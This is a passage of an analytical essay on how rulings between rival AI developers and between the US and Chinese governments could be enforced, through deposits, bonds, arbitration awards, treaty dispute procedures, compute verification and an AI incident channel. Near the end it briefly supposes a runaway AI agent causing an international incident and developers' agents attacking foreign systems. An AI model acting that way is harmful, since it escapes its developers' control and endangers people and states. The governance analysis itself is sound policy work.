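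A deposit can lose its value, as happened at the Memphis exchange. New members had to buy a membership, and if a member failed to pay an award, the exchange could auction his membership and give the proceeds to the winner. A membership was once worth about $20,000, but by 1997 it was worth roughly $2,500, far too little to cover a large award. Developers could avoid this by setting the deposit as a share of each member's annual spending on compute and requiring the member to refill it after every payment from it.

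Deposits also cost developers money even if nobody breaks the rules. At the example's discount factor of 0.95, keeping $37 million idle costs a developer nearly $2 million a quarter, about a tenth of what cooperation is worth to it. Investing the deposit in government bonds would recover part of this cost.

With a *bond*, the developer pays a fee and a bank or insurer promises to cover an award up to a fixed amount. This ties up less of the developer's cash, though a bank may want collateral from a developer that is losing money. If the bond lets an insurer first investigate whether its client broke the contract, the winner could face a second dispute, this time with the insurer. A guarantee that the bank must honour as soon as it sees the award largely avoids this.

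Parties can also wait until a dispute begins to provide security. The Memphis exchange's rules require the defendant to post a bond for the full claim before arbitration, although by the 1990s the exchange did not always insist on it. A developer that expected to lose might refuse to post the bond. The diamond club's rule on appeals is harder to evade, since a loser who provides no security gives up the appeal.

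*Reciprocal access* requires no bank. One developer might rent chips from a rival that uses its models, so that each could retaliate if the other defied a ruling. But the two sides seldom depend on each other equally. Suppose losing access would cost the chip customer $50 million a quarter and the chip supplier only $5 million, even after each switched to its next-best option. With the effective discount factor of 0.76, the customer would obey awards of up to about $158 million, and the supplier only up to about $16 million. The supplier would need to add a deposit of roughly $140 million to make its promise as credible as the customer's.

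Each side can also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to a ruling, as OpenAI did when SpaceX bought Cursor. The contract could require each side to get a panel's permission before cutting the other off, except in an emergency. But a supplier that no longer valued the relationship could ignore that clause too. Secrets make especially bad collateral, because a rival that holds a copy of a developer's model can study it before returning it.

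*Automatic payment* works best for small, frequent claims, such as fee reductions that an expert sets and the customer deducts from its next payment. The supplier does not have to pay anything, so it cannot refuse. If the customer deducts more than the expert allowed, the supplier can reduce its service by the same proportion. A claim against the customer is harder to automate, unless the customer has paid a month in advance or left money with a custodian.

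An automatic system will carry out a decision even if it is wrong. The parties could have it pay claims below perhaps $5 million immediately and larger ones after a week, so that someone has time to correct an arithmetic mistake or catch a forged message. Neither developer should be able to change the software alone.

An order to stop training can be enforced almost automatically if the developer rents its machines. The owner of the data centre could agree in advance to disconnect them when a panel finds a breach, and post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to do so. A neutral owner would have little reason to reject these terms, but one that depended on the developer for most of its revenue might reject them. A developer that owns its data centres would have to switch off the machines itself. If it refused, its rivals could take its deposit and stop cooperating with it, but they could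 not end the training run.

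## What changes when the developers answer to different states?

A developer might obey a ruling to protect its deposit or its supply of chips, but it has less choice if its government forbids it to comply. If a Chinese company and an American one disagree only about a bill for computing power, courts in both countries can enforce an arbitration award. But no court has power over everyone involved if either government bans the payment or is itself accused of breaking an agreement.

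### A commercial award in American and Chinese courts

Suppose developer A, an American company, rents chips in a Malaysian data centre to developer C, a Chinese company. C pays in advance, many of the chips never work, and a tribunal in Singapore orders A to refund $40 million. The United States and China both belong to the New York Convention, so C can ask an American federal court to confirm the award, and has three years to do so. If A had won, it would have had two years to ask a Chinese court to enforce the award. It might have had a better chance in a third country where C had money, since a ruling there would depend less on the Chinese government's view of the case.

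The losing party's most political defence against an award is that enforcing it would offend public policy. American courts interpret this defence narrowly, even when relations with the winner's country are very bad. In the 1960s the American company Parsons & Whittemore was building a paperboard mill in Egypt, but it left during the 1967 war with Israel, when Egypt broke off relations with the United States and an American government agency withdrew its funding. A tribunal ordered the company to pay damages to its Egyptian customer, RAKTA. The company argued that American foreign policy had required it to stop work. In *Parsons & Whittemore v. RAKTA* (1974), a federal appeals court in New York enforced the award anyway, holding that the defence protects a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice" rather than its current foreign policy.

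In China, a court that wants to refuse a foreign award must first get approval from higher courts, ultimately the Supreme People's Court. This makes it harder for a local judge to protect a local company. In 2003 the Supreme People's Court told a lower court to enforce a London award against a Chinese state company that had traded sugar futures abroad without authorisation. The trades broke a mandatory Chinese rule, but the court did not think that enforcing the award would offend public policy.

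The Supreme People's Court took a different view in 2008, in a case involving the Serbian drug company Hemofarm. Hemofarm's Chinese partner had sued their joint venture in a Chinese court and won. An ICC tribunal then decided that the lawsuit had breached the partners' arbitration agreement and awarded damages. The Supreme People's Court approved a refusal to enforce the award because it intruded on China's judicial sovereignty. A would therefore be wise to object early if C sued in China, since a later award that contradicted the Chinese court might be unenforceable there.

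None of these cases concerned a technology that either government considered vital to its security, so they are better evidence about payment disputes than about disputes over frontier models.

The seat affects what A can do before the award. Mainland courts have traditionally refused to freeze assets in support of arbitrations seated abroad. Since 2019, however, a party to a Hong Kong arbitration run by an approved institution has been able to ask them for a freeze. A would have to weigh this advantage against any doubts about how Hong Kong's courts would treat a case that mattered to Beijing.

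### When a government blocks the payment, the evidence or the chips

C could win in court and still not receive the money. In 2011 a federal appeals court in California confirmed an award of about $2.8 million to Iran's defence ministry against Cubic, an American defence company. American sanctions restricted payments to Iran, but the court treated confirming the award as separate from paying it, which might require a licence from the US Treasury. If the US put C under similar sanctions, C could win a $40 million judgment and then wait years for a licence.

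China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars organisations from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. If A had a subsidiary in Shanghai, American law might forbid A to pay while Chinese law punished the subsidiary for A's refusal. An arbitrator can decide that A owes the money but can't exempt A from either law.

Careful drafting solves some smaller problems. In *RTI v. MUR Shipping* (2024), American sanctions on a charterer's parent company threatened to delay its payments in dollars. The charterer offered to pay in euros and cover any extra cost, but the shipowner refused, and the UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner was entitled to insist on the agreed currency. A and C could avoid that argument by naming a second currency and a bank outside both countries.

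Evidence may be harder to get than money. China's Data Security Law requires a company to obtain official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers private tribunals. A company can lose its business licence for a serious violation, so C would probably ask for approval even if the law did not clearly require it. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen as an export to China, even if it happens in New York, so C's engineer might need a licence to inspect A's hardware.

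A federal statute lets American courts order people to produce evidence for foreign tribunals, but in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022) the Supreme Court held that it does not cover private commercial arbitration. A and C would do better to have the Malaysian data centre send its logs directly to a custodian in Singapore from the first day, so that no one would need permission to take them out of China.

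No tribunal can make a developer supply chips that its government forbids it to supply. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The rules apply to Chinese organisations that rent capacity in overseas data centres instead of buying restricted hardware, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

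Suppose such a rule stops A's service four months into a lease, after C has paid $120 million in advance for the first year. C has received $40 million of service, and replacing the other eight months would cost it $130 million. The contract should specify whether A owes C the unused $80 million, the full $130 million or nothing. A would probably agree to the refund but not to the extra $50 million, because it can't control American export policy. A bank in a third country could hold the annual payment and release $10 million to A each month. When the rule took effect, the $80 million would still be in the bank, and C would not have to recover it from A.

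### Why Britain and Iran paid

A government can be a party to an ordinary commercial arbitration. If A's customer were a computing centre owned by the Chinese state, an American court could confirm an award against it, because American law makes an exception to state immunity for arbitration. A Chinese law in force since 2024 has a similar exception. But courts can generally seize only property that a state uses for business, and it isn't clear that they could hear a dispute over a government's security policy. Governments have sometimes obeyed rulings on such disputes anyway.

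During the American Civil War, Britain was neutral, but a shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The ship captured or destroyed more than 60 Union vessels. The United States said Britain should have stopped it from leaving port. In 1871 the two countries signed a treaty to let five arbitrators decide, one each from the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. The treaty required the arbitrators to apply the rule that a neutral country must use "due diligence" to prevent anyone from equipping such ships in its territory.

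The arbitration nearly collapsed when the United States also sought compensation for the war lasting longer, which Britain would never have paid. The arbitrators saved the arbitration by excluding that claim early. In 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. Britain's own arbitrator dissented, but Britain paid the following year.

Britain had good reasons to pay. It had the world's largest merchant fleet, so it would gain from the same rule whenever it was at war and other states were neutral. The 1871 treaty sent other disputes to neutral decision-makers too, and Britain expected to win some of them. In 1877 a commission ordered the United States to pay $5.5 million for fishing rights off Canada, and the United States objected strongly but paid.

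The rule in the *Alabama* case would suit AI incidents. Two governments could each promise to use due diligence to prevent their developers' agents from attacking systems in the other country. An arbitrator would then have to decide only whether a government had supervised a developer carefully enough, not whether it had ordered an attack.

Iran and the United States trusted each other much less in 1981, after Iran had held American diplomats and citizens hostage for 444 days. The agreement that freed them created a tribunal in The Hague with three Iranian members, three American members and three from other countries. The United States had frozen roughly $12 billion of Iranian assets, and the agreement put $1 billion of this into an account at a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

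The top-ups mattered because the tribunal eventually awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. Iran stopped keeping the balance above $500 million in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that this breached the agreement. By then most of the private American claims had been resolved. In 1984, two Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague, which halted the tribunal's work for some months, but it later resumed.

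The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal paid Americans who won claims against Iran from an account funded with Iranian assets. Iranians who won against American companies had no such account and needed American courts to enforce their awards. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an award against Avco, an American manufacturer, because the tribunal had misled the company about what evidence it needed. The tribunal later ordered the US government to compensate Iran. If developers in rival states copy this arrangement, each should fund an account, since neither could count on the courts of the other's state.

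The frozen money made the arrangement possible. A pact between the United States and China would have to start without such money, so each government would have to put funds in a third country voluntarily, before it had lost anything.

### Retaliation, a broken appeal body and a rejected award

If a government loses a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute and does not change its policy, the winner can ask for permission to suspend trade benefits of equivalent value. An arbitrator sets the amount if the two governments disagree. In 2019 an arbitrator let China impose measures worth up to about $3.6 billion a year on American goods, after the United States failed to correct its method of calculating certain import duties.

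Enforcing a ruling through trade retaliation works poorly when the winning state is small. In 2007 an arbitrator let Antigua retaliate against the United States for up to $21 million a year over restrictions on online gambling. Antigua buys so little from the United States that retaliation would barely have hurt, and the United States did not lift the restrictions. China and the United States could hurt each other far more, but retaliation over AI might involve cutting off chips or minerals, which would also damage the country that did it.

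A losing state can also disable the tribunal. The WTO's Appellate Body needed three members to hear an appeal. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the body was exceeding its powers, and by December 2019 only one member remained. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, so the dispute was left unresolved.

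Some governments have partly repaired the system. In 2020 a group that included China and the European Union set up an interim arrangement under a WTO rule that allows voluntary arbitration. Its members agreed in advance to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal and should normally decide within 90 days. In 2025 arbitrators ruled against China on several points in a case about Chinese courts that had barred patent owners from suing abroad. The United States has not joined the arrangement. Developers and governments could avoid the original problem by letting an outside institution fill any vacancy the parties don't.

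Export controls are even harder for such a system to handle. China complained to the WTO about American chip restrictions in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to decide national security questions.

China took a similar view of a tribunal's authority in the South China Sea. The Philippines brought a case in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part, so the president of another court appointed an arbitrator in its place. In 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China called the award "null and void". It controlled several of the disputed reefs, and the Convention provided no financial or trade sanctions to pressure China.

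The United States has behaved in much the same way. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Appointing arbitrators for an absent party allows a case to continue but doesn't give that party a reason to obey the ruling.

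### A treaty with its own dispute procedure

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that includes a procedure for accusations between governments. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper's authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods.

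Many researchers and governments reject that goal. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up useful technology and that the political will for it does not exist. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The procedure would be just as useful under a milder treaty, such as one that only required safety tests.

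1. A government that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, the treaty's director-general and its Executive Council.
2. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and provides an explanation within five days.
3. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining government can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate, and can request an inspection.
4. The Council can have the treaty's technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
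5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes.

The procedure draws on three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Article IX gives an accused government ten days to answer. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because AI changes so fast. Article XIV lets the Convention's Executive Council help settle disputes by whatever means it considers appropriate, and encourages governments to take cases to the International Court of Justice. Article XII allows collective measures such as sanctions, and sends the most serious cases to the United Nations.

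The proposal departs from its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in a way that could make it fail. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any inspection, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a council of 41 governments vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused government can't stop it alone. The two-member council is meant to keep the countries with the most power over AI in control of the treaty, but it leaves nobody neutral to decide between them.

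A government whose request was blocked could still take protective actions if it had credible evidence, and the Council would review those actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that quick rulings would persuade governments to wait. But if the accused government can veto the inspection, the complaining government gains little by waiting and may act on its own intelligence. The coalition would be safer if inspections went ahead by default and a few other countries, chosen in advance, could break a tie.

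Another proposal would give a ruling force without an attack. Each government could install switches in the other's monitored chip clusters that would let it shut them down permanently. This is meant to discourage withdrawal from the treaty, but it would also let a government punish a rival that had done nothing wrong. The switches should therefore be built to work only with a tribunal's approval, perhaps through a code that a neutral body holds.

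### No ruling without detection

A tribunal can't rule on a breach that nobody notices. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which AI agreements governments could verify. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres and that governments will use AI for secret work.

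| What governments might agree to do | Can they verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

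A limit on training would regulate computation in data centres. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what its chips are calculating. One scheme in the study would add special-purpose verification hardware to data centres and create a jointly verified data centre that could check records from the others without revealing their secrets. A government would then have to prove that it was complying, and its rival would examine the proof.

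Scher worked on both the study and the proposed treaty, so the two are not independent. The treaty would at first rely on inspectors instead of the new hardware. Any group of more than 16 high-end chips would have to be kept at a monitored site, where inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Counting chips is simpler than checking calculations, but a government with military models in the same building may not accept foreign inspectors there. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between transparency and security the central political obstacle to some agreements.

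Even good monitoring raises suspicions that someone has to investigate. Suppose monitors raise an alarm in 90 per cent of the quarters when a country breaks a training limit, and in 5 per cent of the quarters when it doesn't. If countries break the limit in 20 out of 1,000 quarters, the monitors will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27 per cent of alarms will be correct. Now suppose that inspectors with the same error rates visit after every alarm, and that their mistakes are independent of the monitors'. They will confirm about 16 of the real breaches and wrongly confirm two or three of the false alarms, so about 87 per cent of the breaches they confirm will be real.

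That might justify an order for more monitoring, but hardly a military strike. A treaty should therefore set a higher standard of proof for harsher remedies, but the proposed dispute article sets no standard.

### The US–China AI dialogue

No public document suggests that the US and Chinese governments plan to create a tribunal for AI disputes. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

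The channel's details are still unclear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. A commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. The last question comes closest to adjudication, because somebody would have to decide whether a government had failed to report.

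Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain most difficult.

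The next US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By early December neither government was known to have published an outcome, and it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place.

After an incident, the worst mistake would be to treat a runaway AI agent as a deliberate attack, and a reliable channel could still prevent it. Russia and Britain faced a similar danger in 1904. A Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats, and killed two men. Many people in Britain wanted war. Instead, the two governments asked five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, to find out what had happened. The admirals reported within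 about four months that no torpedo boats had been there. Russia paid roughly £65,000 in compensation, although the commission could not order it to pay.

The United States and China could set up a similar commission through the incident channel without first agreeing on any limits to AI. Each could name two engineers in advance, and those four could choose a fifth from a third country. The governments would have to decide beforehand which logs the engineers could see, because neither is likely to open its developers' systems for the first time during a crisis.
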